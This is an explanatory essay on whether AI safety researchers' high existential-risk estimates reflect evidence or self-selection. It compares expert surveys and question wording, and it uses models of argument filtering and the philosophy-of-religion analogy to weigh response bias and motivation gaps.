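# Do high AI risk estimates from safety researchers reflect evidence or self-selection?

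## What is being asked, and where selection can enter

Estimates of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to end in disaster for humanity vary greatly depending on which people in the field are asked. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees how probable human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% among the 59 attendees whose answers it includes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put a similar question in October 2023 to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and their median was 5%.

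Figures like these reach governments and funders as expert opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic drew over 110 million views in September 2026 and made estimates of 10%, 20% and more an issue for lawmakers and investors; Senator Bernie Sanders was convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the subject, calls expert estimates "important inputs for prioritization and policy decisions". The summit's organisers asked the same 59 people how the field should divide its resources. The figures also stay in use for years. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 survey as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 language models.

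A legislator or donor who hears a safety researcher's risk estimate usually cannot check the reasoning behind it and has to treat it as testimony. How much to trust the estimate then depends partly on how the researcher came to believe it.

### The terms and the two questions

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. A risk estimate, usually called p(doom) online, is the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A safety researcher works to study or reduce severe risks from advanced AI, through technical research or policy. A machine learning researcher publishes on AI systems or builds them, whatever their view of the risk. The groups overlap, since a safety researcher who publishes at a large machine learning conference belongs to both.

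The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. It suits this subject better than the average, which a few very high answers can pull upward (the average was 34% at the summit and 16% in the 2023 survey). The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. At the summit it ran from 14% to 50%, so about a quarter of these safety leaders put the risk at 50% or higher.

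The two surveys asked slightly different questions. Grace and colleagues asked about "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment, with no deadline in the main version. The summit question set a deadline of 2100 but did not name AI as the cause. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, given the event and the rest of the questionnaire, but one wrote that most of their probability came from effects further downstream, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore not strictly a risk estimate in the sense just defined.

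Attendees also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another would not call humanity disempowered if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans of the present-day kind remained. Wording probably accounts for some of the gap between 5% and 25%, but it is unlikely to account for most of it, because Grace and colleagues tried three wordings on different respondents and got medians of 5%, 10% and 5%.

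### Four points at which selection acts

Selection here means any process that makes the people whose estimates reach the public differ in their views from the people they seem to speak for. Self-selection is the kind in which people join a group because of what they already believe. Selection can act at four points.

One place selection can enter is the decision to join the field. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in three has far more reason to spend a career preventing it than someone who puts it at one in a million. The summit's organisers describe their own respondents as a self-selected group that probably leans towards people already convinced that the risks deserve dedicated attention. A reader of the survey added that people who expect human-level AI to be very far off are also less likely to think of its safety as urgent work.

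Selection can begin before anyone enters the field, because listening to the arguments is voluntary and people who find the opening argument weak tend to leave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a public event at Harvard University gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before they had heard anything. The study attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to the self-selected audience, and also to changed wording, answer boxes in place of free numbers, and two years of rapid AI progress. Even with generous allowance for all of these factors, the audience at such an event is not typical of machine learning researchers.

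Selection can also enter when sceptics decline to answer a survey. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey from more than a decade earlier, reproduces a reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research. Dreyfus would not answer "such a biased questionnaire" and thought that even framing the question was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom were worried about this kind of selection, so they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal e-mail. Three then answered. Asked when machines would reach a high level of general intelligence, two gave an earlier date than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third gave a date between the two. These three did not look more sceptical than the rest of their group, but they are too few to settle anything, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus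 would presumably have kept refusing.

People also ignore questionnaires for reasons unrelated to their opinions. A researcher invited to the 2023 survey told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she generally does not answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the people who do answer are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, tried to keep opinion from affecting who responded. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

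The summit had a further filter because respondents had to be invited. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, which the commenter guessed made up about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Someone from the survey's side agreed that the group leaned this way and thought it fair for an event about existential risk. The published results also exclude respondents who did not consent to sharing their answers.

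The last place selection can enter is the choice of whom to quote. The Axios article gives figures from four people: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (over 10% within a decade), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25% that things go very badly). None of them gives a number below 10%, although half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or less. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, leads with an accurate figure from the 2022 edition of the same survey, in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. However, the median answer on extinction or disempowerment in that edition was 5%, and in the much larger 2023 edition the 48% had fallen to 38%. The page also collects warnings from prominent scientists.

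These filters have different effects. Selection at entry changes what safety researchers believe as a group, so even a perfect survey of them would reflect it. Selection in who answers makes a survey unrepresentative of the group. Selective quotation can mislead the public about the results even when the survey is sound.

### Three explanations of one number

A safety researcher who gives a risk estimate of 25% could have reached it in any of three ways. She may have held that estimate before she met anyone in the field, and applied for the job because of it. She may have entered the field with an estimate of 5% and raised it over several years as she read papers and watched AI systems misbehave. Or she may have entered at 5% and drifted up because her colleagues all said 25% or more, the people paying her salary agreed, and a much lower figure would have made her seem not to take the work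 seriously. A single survey would record 25% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish self-selection from evidence or social influence.

Asking respondents a few more questions on the same day gives only limited help in separating evidence from self-selection. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the concepts of safety research were also the least concerned. Grace and colleagues similarly report that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Knowledge may raise the estimates, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, so the pattern would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind. It would also appear if people picked up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same colleagues.

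The summit survey produced a small dispute of this kind. The commenter who objected to the guest list also complained that the organisers had given attendees memos by prominent community members to read, then polled them and presented the result as what the field's leaders think. The memos were about which risks deserve more resources, not how large the total risk is. The person who replied conceded that some people had answered after reading the memos, but said that many had probably answered earlier and that many would have thought about these questions before the survey. The same person admitted to lacking full data on who had answered when, and the published answers are consistent with either account.

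To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, ideally from before they took an interest, or present the arguments to people who did not choose to hear them and see whether their estimates change. Even then, the explanations would not fully separate, because someone can form a high estimate from evidence before joining the field. The nineteen-year-old with a 25% estimate, for example, may have got it from a careful reading of the arguments.

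### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion is a much older example of a field whose members hold an unusual view. They study, among other things, whether God exists, and they believe in God far more often than other philosophers do. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) describes three earlier surveys that all found this difference. In the oldest, published in 2014 with 931 respondents, 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. That survey included only 47 philosophers of religion, but two later surveys included more and found that 73.1% were theists compared with 23.9% of other philosophers, and 60.5% compared with 15%.

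These figures could reflect the judgment of the people who know the arguments best, or they could reflect who chooses to enter the field. De Cruz asked philosophers of religion which came first, the belief or the career. In written answers from 139 of them, 43.9% named a religious upbringing or identity as a reason for choosing the subject, while 33.1% named philosophical interest. Only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. Across the whole sample, 17 people had gone from religious belief to unbelief or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. If those answers are right, studying the subject cannot explain why the field has so many theists, since slightly more people lost religious belief than gained it. De Cruz's explanation is that the subject attracts people to whom religion already matters, and that lifelong atheists seldom take it up.

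The evidence is limited because respondents volunteered through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and they were describing their own pasts. De Cruz expects philosophers, who like to think that argument guides them, to have understated the other influences on their views.

Who enters a field does not fully explain its members' views either. Draper and Nichols argue in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion* that group norms also contribute. They write that philosophers of religion often dismiss a position because it conflicts with scripture, and that influential members of the field encourage Christian colleagues to take the truth of Christian doctrine as their starting point. Someone who entered the field as a believer may have remained one partly because of these norms.

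None of this shows that the theists are wrong. De Cruz applies the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that a person who discovers an irrelevant influence on a belief should revise it only if the discovery gives good independent reason to think the belief mistaken. A Christian who learns that his upbringing drew him to the subject has no such reason to doubt his arguments, unless Christians turn out to be worse at philosophy. De Cruz concludes that self-selection on its own is not a compelling reason for philosophers to change their views. She is more troubled by two problems that accompany it. People surrounded by the like-minded can mistake local agreement for general agreement, and a field whose members share a background may leave whole groups of alternative views unexamined.

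That argument concerns what the philosopher himself should believe. An outsider who cannot assess the arguments has a different question, which is whether to defer to the specialists. Imagine that one student in ten believes in God whether or not God exists, and that nearly everyone who takes up philosophy of religion comes from that tenth. The field will then be full of theists in either case, so the headcount should not move the outsider towards theism or away from it. People who changed their minds after entering the field are more informative, at least where group pressure does not explain the change. In De Cruz's sample, they split 17 to 13.

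## How large the gap is between the two groups

The surveys of philosophers asked specialists and everyone else the same question about God, but the 25% and 5% medians for AI risk come from separate surveys. Those surveys were conducted more than two years apart, used different wording, and recruited people in very different ways, so part of the difference could come from the surveys rather than the respondents.

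### Surveys of safety researchers

Surveys of safety researchers are few and small. The 59 published answers from the February 2026 summit range from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but there was a second cluster at 50% and above, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer from a safety leader, 5%, matched the median answer from machine learning researchers in 2023. The published results don't include a response rate.

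Two older surveys have known response rates. A 2020 survey of safety researchers went to 135 people, and 75 (56%) answered. A 2021 survey went to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) answered. Their risk estimates differ, so neither is a firm baseline.

The 2021 survey includes a useful check on how safety researchers see their own field. In 2017, its organiser had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put more than a 10% chance on the future permanently losing much of its value because researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem. On the survey question closest to that prediction, 11 of the 19 technical safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) gave more than 10%. With only 19 people, the result is consistent with a true share anywhere between about a third and four-fifths, but it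 is at least a reason for caution about guessing the field's opinion from its best-known members.

### Surveys of machine learning researchers

The standard source for the other group is AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

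Almost every respondent answered two questions about extreme outcomes. For one, they had to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for extremely bad was 5% and the mean 9%. One respondent in ten gave it at least 25%.

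The other question dealt with extinction directly, and each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

- The main version, on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", is the source of the 5% median. Its 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points.
- The second version named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and left the outcome the same. Among 661 people the median was 10%, the mean 19.4% and the standard deviation 26 points.
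- The third version was the main one with a limit of the next 100 years. Among 655 people the median was 5%, the mean 14.4% and the standard deviation 22.2 points.

These answers had hardly changed since the 2022 edition, in which the first two versions also had medians of 5% and 10%. But over the same year, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

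AI Impacts has since published a 2024 edition. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

There are signs that opinion has shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two questions differ, and neither measures respondents' probability estimates. A researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks and still put the chance of extinction at 2%. But if risk estimates have risen along with support for a slowdown,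 comparing safety leaders in 2026 with machine learning researchers in 2023 overstates the current gap.

One large survey seems at first to contradict all of this. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries about their values, their hopes for the technology and the part the public should play in it, and published the results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Respondents answered a question about risk in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Only about 3% reportedly named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that on the whole researchers are not concerned about it.

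AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4% and says the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. It also found no report of any effort to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. These criticisms are fair, though AI Impacts has a rival survey. The low figure is probably due more to the open-ended question, because people who would put a number on extinction if asked may well not bring it up themselves.

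### Comparing like with like

The table sets the questions side by side. All of the 2023 rows come from the same survey.

| Survey and group | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 summit, safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | Before 2100 | Asked directly | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| 2023, machine learning researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI | Next 100 years | Asked directly | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
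| 2023, machine learning researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI | None | Asked directly | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2023, machine learning researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Loss of control over AI | None | Asked directly | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 2023, machine learning researchers | "Extremely bad", with extinction as the example | High-level machine intelligence | Long run | Divided 100% among five outcomes | Median 5%, mean 9% |
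| 2021, 19 safety researchers | Drastic, permanent loss of future value | Unsolved technical safety problems | None | Asked directly | 58% gave more than 10% |
| 2024 London survey, AI researchers | Existential risk | AI | None | Volunteered | About 3% named it |

The first two rows are the closest match because both questions set a deadline, count disempowerment as well as extinction, and ask for a number. The safety leaders' median is five times as high as the machine learning researchers', but their mean is only about 2.4 times as high, because a minority of very worried machine learning researchers pulls that group's mean up. The difference is about 20 percentage points on either measure. Chance does not explain it, since the sampling uncertainty is about 3 points for the safety leaders' mean, which is based on only 59 answers, and under 1 point for the machine learning researchers' mean.

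The summit attendees estimated the risk by 2100, which was 74 years away, while the machine learning researchers estimated it over a full century. The longer period should, if anything, raise the researchers' estimates and narrow the gap. The effect is probably very small, because removing the deadline left the researchers' median at 5% and raised their mean by less than 2 points.

A more serious mismatch is that the summit question did not mention AI, so some of the 25% belongs to other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Medians cannot be subtracted exactly, but as a rough guide, an attendee with a total of 25% would have to assign 20 points to other causes to bring the AI share down to 5%. People who attended a summit where so much of the discussion was about AI seem unlikely to have attributed four-fifths of the danger to something else. If other causes account for 5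 points, the AI share is 20% and the ratio is still four to one.

None of the questions is about extinction alone. The wording "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes futures where people survive but have lost control, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has the impression that AI researchers are commonly more worried about those disasters. Both groups might give much lower figures for extinction alone, and these surveys cannot show whether the gap would shrink in proportion.

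The two groups overlap more than their medians suggest. For the main 2023 question, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range 19 points wide. The bottom of that range must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so the top lies between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of machine learning researchers therefore gave answers of roughly 20% or more, close to the typical safety leader's 25%. For the version about loss of control, the range is 29 points wide, so its top is at least 29%, and at least a quarter of machine learning researchers gave a higher estimate than the median safety leader.

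Machine learning researchers also share some of the safety researchers' priorities. In the 2023 survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority. After reading a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want and not just what they literally ask for, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The machine learning researchers do not dismiss the danger, so much of the disagreement between the groups seems to be about how likely and how urgent it is.

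### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, so comparing the answers tests how much the wording matters. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances and 10% for extinction from humans losing control of AI systems. The broader question should have received the higher estimate, because any extinction that comes from losing control of AI systems also comes from AI advances. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but random samples of the same population should not differ in that direction. Naming a specific route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine.

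The jump in the median from 5% to 10% makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median reaches 10% as soon as half of them give 10% or more. Across the three versions, the share giving at least 10% varied from 41% to 51%, so a ten-point shift in that share was enough to double the median. The means, which do not jump like this, differed by 5 points at most. Someone who thinks the loss-of-control version is the fairest match for what safety researchers worry about can compare the summit's 25% with 10%, which makes the safety leaders' figure two and a half times as high instead of five times.

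Asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowers their estimate for the worst one, because they also have to leave room for the others, several of which are pleasant. In the five-outcome question, the "extremely bad" category should cover at least as much as extinction does, and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines exist, which should raise their estimates further. Yet their mean was 9%, while the same population gave means of 14% to 19% when asked about extinction directly. The summit organisers asked for a single free-standing probability, and their attendees might also have given lower figures if they had been asked the five-outcome question.

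Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines could outperform humans at every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years when people were asked for the year in which the chance reaches a given level, but 34 years when they were asked for the chance of success by a given year.

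By far the most extreme result comes from a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which both the survey paper and AI Impacts' FAQ discuss. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A change that large would turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 20 million.

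If machine learning researchers were as suggestible as that, we could infer almost nothing about their beliefs from their 5%. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that they are. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. The answers also include many 10s and 50s, which are hard to interpret as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. As far as Grace knows, nobody has yet replicated the effect.

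The first of these arguments is reasonable, but it assumes that people had an estimate before they were asked. Many researchers may have had none, and 5% may be what a sensible person writes when asked for the probability of something that seems unlikely but not absurd. Such an answer would depend heavily on the format of the question. Safety researchers have usually thought about the number before, so the format may affect their answers less. These surveys don't show whether a "1 in X" format would lower both groups' estimates equally or mainly lower those of machine learning researchers, which would widen the gap.

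Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" point of view, and he argued that asking in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The main question also gives no mechanism, so respondents may be guessing about very different events. The loss-of-control version does give one, and the people who saw it gave higher answers.

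AI Impacts replies that extinction takes up a small part of the questionnaire. Most questions are about the pace of progress, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry or write a hit song. Half the respondents also considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. Grace does not treat the answers as reliable forecasts, but she defends asking about extinction because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and the survey showed that they were wrong. She also argues that policymakers act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone asks researchers for theirs.

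Dietterich's complaint about promoting an idea is mostly about the survey's effect on public debate. For measuring the gap, it matters whether the framing raised the machine learning researchers' answers more than the safety leaders'. That seems unlikely, because the safety leaders were asked about human extinction in connection with an event called the Summit on Existential Security.

The London survey's open question avoids this kind of framing, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher can put 5% on extinction and still write about deepfakes when asked what worries them. The 2023 survey suggests that many would. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information and 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control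 their populations. With so many other worries, it is not surprising that few people name extinction first. The London survey's 3% is a reasonable measure of how often existential risk is at the front of researchers' minds, but comparing it with the summit's 25% would greatly exaggerate the gap.

### Who answers the broad survey

A low response rate can distort a survey even when every question is fair. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey answer it, and 40% of them put the risk at 10% or more. Respondents with that view then make up 6% of everyone invited. The other 85% could all disagree or all agree, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. With the 56% response rate of the 2020 safety survey, the same 40% would put the true share between 22% and 67%. Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about the people who did not reply.

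Response bias occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Suppose 18 of 100 invited researchers are worried, meaning they put the risk at 10% or more, and worried researchers are three times as likely to answer as the rest. If a third of the worried researchers and a ninth of the other 82 reply, the survey gets 6 answers from the first group and about 9 from the second, for a response rate of 15%. Worried researchers then make up 40% of the answers, more than twice their true share of 18%. In general, if *s* is the share of worried researchers in the survey and they are *k* times as likely to answer, their true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 0.4 and *k* at 3, that gives 0.18.

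A factor of three would require people's opinions about extinction to affect whether they replied, and AI Impacts designed the survey to remove the obvious ways that could happen. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier editions, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about it. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its alarm about AI. Response rates before reminders were similar for all the logos, at 8% to 9%. This wasn't a careful experiment, since she was trying to raise the response rate, but a strong effect of the institute's name would probably have shown up.

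The team also offered payment. At first it offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was generous pay even for AI researchers. Payment helps because it gives people a reason to answer that doesn't depend on their views on extinction, so even those who find the subject silly may reply.

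For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry replied at 61% of the average rate, women at 66% and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. The low rate among highly cited people fits the guess of the researcher who told Scientific American that respondents would be more junior. But academics and people in industry had the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, and most other characteristics made little difference to people's views about advanced AI. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and respondents who had taken their first degree there gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. More replies from people in Asia would probably have raised the overall estimate.

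Such comparisons can detect bias only if opinions vary with career or geography. They would miss it if sceptical and worried people with identical CVs responded at different rates, so AI Impacts also looked at people with little personal stake in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which suggests that professional safety researchers made up at most roughly that share. The median was 5% both for respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought and for all respondents. Safety enthusiasts answering in large numbers therefore cannot have produced the 5%.

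The check is weaker against the opposite problem, committed sceptics not taking part. Dietterich, for example, has clearly thought about the subject but is missing from the results. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. In the worst case, all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Counting them would lower the share of people who put it at 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

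That leaves the much larger number who never opened the questionnaire. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to quickly explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as more pressure to slow AI down. Grace infers that something like 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, although she thinks the real figure is lower. Suppose it is 10%, that all of those people dismiss the risk, and that the remaining non-respondents think like the people who answered. The dismissers would then make up 8.5% of everyone contacted, and the share giving at least a 10% risk would fall from a reported 40% to about 37%. Twelve replies are very weak evidence for the 10% assumption, but the calculation shows that a modest boycott would change the result only slightly, and that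 overturning it would take something closer to the factor of three.

Critics of the AI Impacts survey mostly suspect that it makes machine learning researchers look more worried than they are. If they are right, the true median for that group is below 5%, and correcting the published figure, even by a factor of three, would widen the gap between them and the safety leaders. The gap would narrow only if worried researchers were less likely to reply, and the only clear hint of that is the low response from Asia.

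The gap could also be smaller than it appears because of response bias on the safety side, since the summit results include only people who answered and agreed to share their answers. About three-quarters of them put the risk at 14% or higher, whereas between 41% and 51% of machine learning researchers put it at 10% or higher. For selective answering alone to explain that difference, attendees with high estimates would need to have been at least three or four times as likely as other attendees to appear in the results. All the attendees had accepted an invitation to the same small meeting about existential risk, so it is hard to see why their willingness to answer would have varied that much.

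## The case that self-selection explains the estimates

If neither question wording nor missing replies can account for the gap, safety researchers and machine learning researchers hold different views about the risk. The self-selection explanation is that most of this difference existed before the safety researchers took their jobs, because of who kept listening to the arguments and who then chose the work. This could happen without anyone being dishonest or foolish, whether the true risk is high or negligible.

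### The argument filter

The economist Philip Trammell described an argument filter in a blog post that Noosphere89 (2025) quotes at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. Only people who find the early arguments for a claim good enough ever hear the later ones. Someone hears an opening argument for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. If the argument seems too weak, they drop the subject. If it seems good enough, they explain what still bothers them and hear a further argument in reply, which they judge in the same way. Trammell treats how strong an argument seems to a person as its true strength plus a random error that averages zero, so he doesn't assume that anyone is biased.

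Suppose the case for a claim has five rounds, and each round persuades 60% of the people who hear it. If 1,000 people hear the opening argument, the numbers fall like this:

| Round | Hear the argument | Leave unpersuaded | Go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| 3 | 360 | 144 | 216 |
| 4 | 216 | 86 | 130 |
| 5 | 130 | 52 | 78 |

The 78 people who remain are about 8% of those who started, and they all believe the claim because everyone who doubted it has left. Of the 922 sceptics, 640 left after one or two rounds, so the believers can truthfully say that most of their critics haven't heard the bulk of the case.

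An individual sceptic also looks wrong to most people who heard the argument she rejected. At the third round, for example, 360 people heard the argument and 216 accepted it, including all 78 believers. The same proportion, 60%, accepted the argument at every other round, even though 92% of the original audience rejected the case at some point. The sceptics also disagree about what is wrong with the case, since 400 of them object to the opening argument and only 52 to the last.

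In this simple version, the last argument still persuades only 60% of its listeners. Real audiences probably become easier to persuade as they shrink, because some people are more receptive to the whole line of thought than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 have a 90% chance of accepting each argument and the other half have a 30% chance. The first argument persuades 60% of the full group, as before. By the fifth round, about 99% of the remaining listeners come from the receptive half, and the argument persuades 89% of them. Someone who looked only at that round would conclude that the final argument was extremely strong.

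None of these numbers depends on whether the claim is true. A true claim may well have better arguments, in which case fewer people would leave. If each round persuaded 80% instead of 60%, 328 of the 1,000 would remain instead of 78. But everyone who remained would accept the claim in either case, so an outsider can't judge whether it is true from their agreement. The share of people who left would be some evidence, but nobody keeps a list of those who read one article about AI risk and lost interest.

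Trammell adds that if people picked at random had to hear all the arguments, most would not be persuaded. That depends on how the arguments support the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all five, 92% of a random audience would reject at least one and so reject the conclusion. If they are separate reasons for the conclusion and accepting any three is enough to persuade someone, 68% would be persuaded. In that case, most of the people who left early would have been persuaded if they had stayed. Safety researchers and their critics disagree about which structure fits AI. Critics tend to see a series of things that must all go wrong, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that any one of many separate failures would be enough. The filter exists in both cases, but it misleads an outsider much more if the critics are right.

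Charlie Steiner, a reader of the post, thought the model would be more realistic if people met all the arguments at different rates and eventually tired of the subject, but didn't expect this to change the result much. That seems right, because those who persist will still mostly be those who like what they hear. Noosphere89 reproduces another exchange, about 1a3orn's point that a weak opening argument can protect the rest of the case. This was compared to advance-fee fraud, where an implausible first e-mail puts off everyone who would have caused trouble later.

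The five-round example shows how large that effect could be. If the opening argument persuades only 20% of people, and the other four still persuade 60% each, then 200 people hear the second argument instead of 600. The number of sceptics who have heard anything beyond the opening falls from 522 to 174, so a worse opening argument would leave believers facing a third as many informed critics. 1a3orn did not think anyone needs to intend this, since a belief system with a weak opening argument will tend to survive better than one without it.

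*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides some evidence of this kind of filtering with AI risk, since the event's audience was already very worried before the speakers began.

The 2023 survey of machine learning researchers provides a weaker test. Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment among respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, against 5% among those who had given it little or very little. Self-selection and learning from evidence could each produce this difference, but four points is small beside the 20 points that separate the two groups' medians. Having thought a lot about the subject, for whatever reason, therefore can't account for most of the gap.

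A more dramatic figure from the same survey is probably a misprint. In one table of the preprint, 34% of people who had thought little and 71% of people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. But another table gives the second group's median answer as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Two entries in the first table seem to have been swapped. Switching them back gives 34% and 41%, which fits the 38% of all respondents who answered at least 10%.

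### Who has a reason to argue full time

Selection can also affect which arguments exist. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety argued that estimates such as 80% by 2070 seemed too high because a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time building the case for AI risk, while no community had put as much effort into the case against it.

Another member of the group explained why this would happen without anyone planning it. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million is unlikely to spend years arguing against the field. If a safety researcher asks them for objections on the spot, the objections will probably be poor, and the field will have good answers ready. With several years of work, they might produce much stronger ones. The missing critics could include neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks will be enough,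 engineers who think progress is slow, and policy specialists who expect society to cope.

Nobody adds the missing critics' objections together either. Some safety researchers say that every newcomer doubts them for a different reason, and that they can answer each one individually. Suppose the field has 50 considerations on its side, and 20 newcomers each bring five opposing considerations that no other newcomer raises. If all the considerations carry equal weight, the field wins every conversation by 50 to 5, even though the newcomers have 100 between them.

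*Motivation gaps* (titotal, 2024) gives the fullest account of why the critics are missing. titotal, a sceptic about AI risk who finds much of the existing criticism hostile or lazy, starts with an imaginary man called Dave. Dave has never thought about religion until two polite Christians knock on his door with brochures and well-prepared arguments. He decides to wait for the atheists to call before making up his mind, but none come. He looks for them online, finds a forum full of crude jokes, and concludes that God is probably real. His mistake is to treat the difference in quality as evidence, when people who believe that others face eternal punishment have much more reason to go out and persuade them than people who don't.

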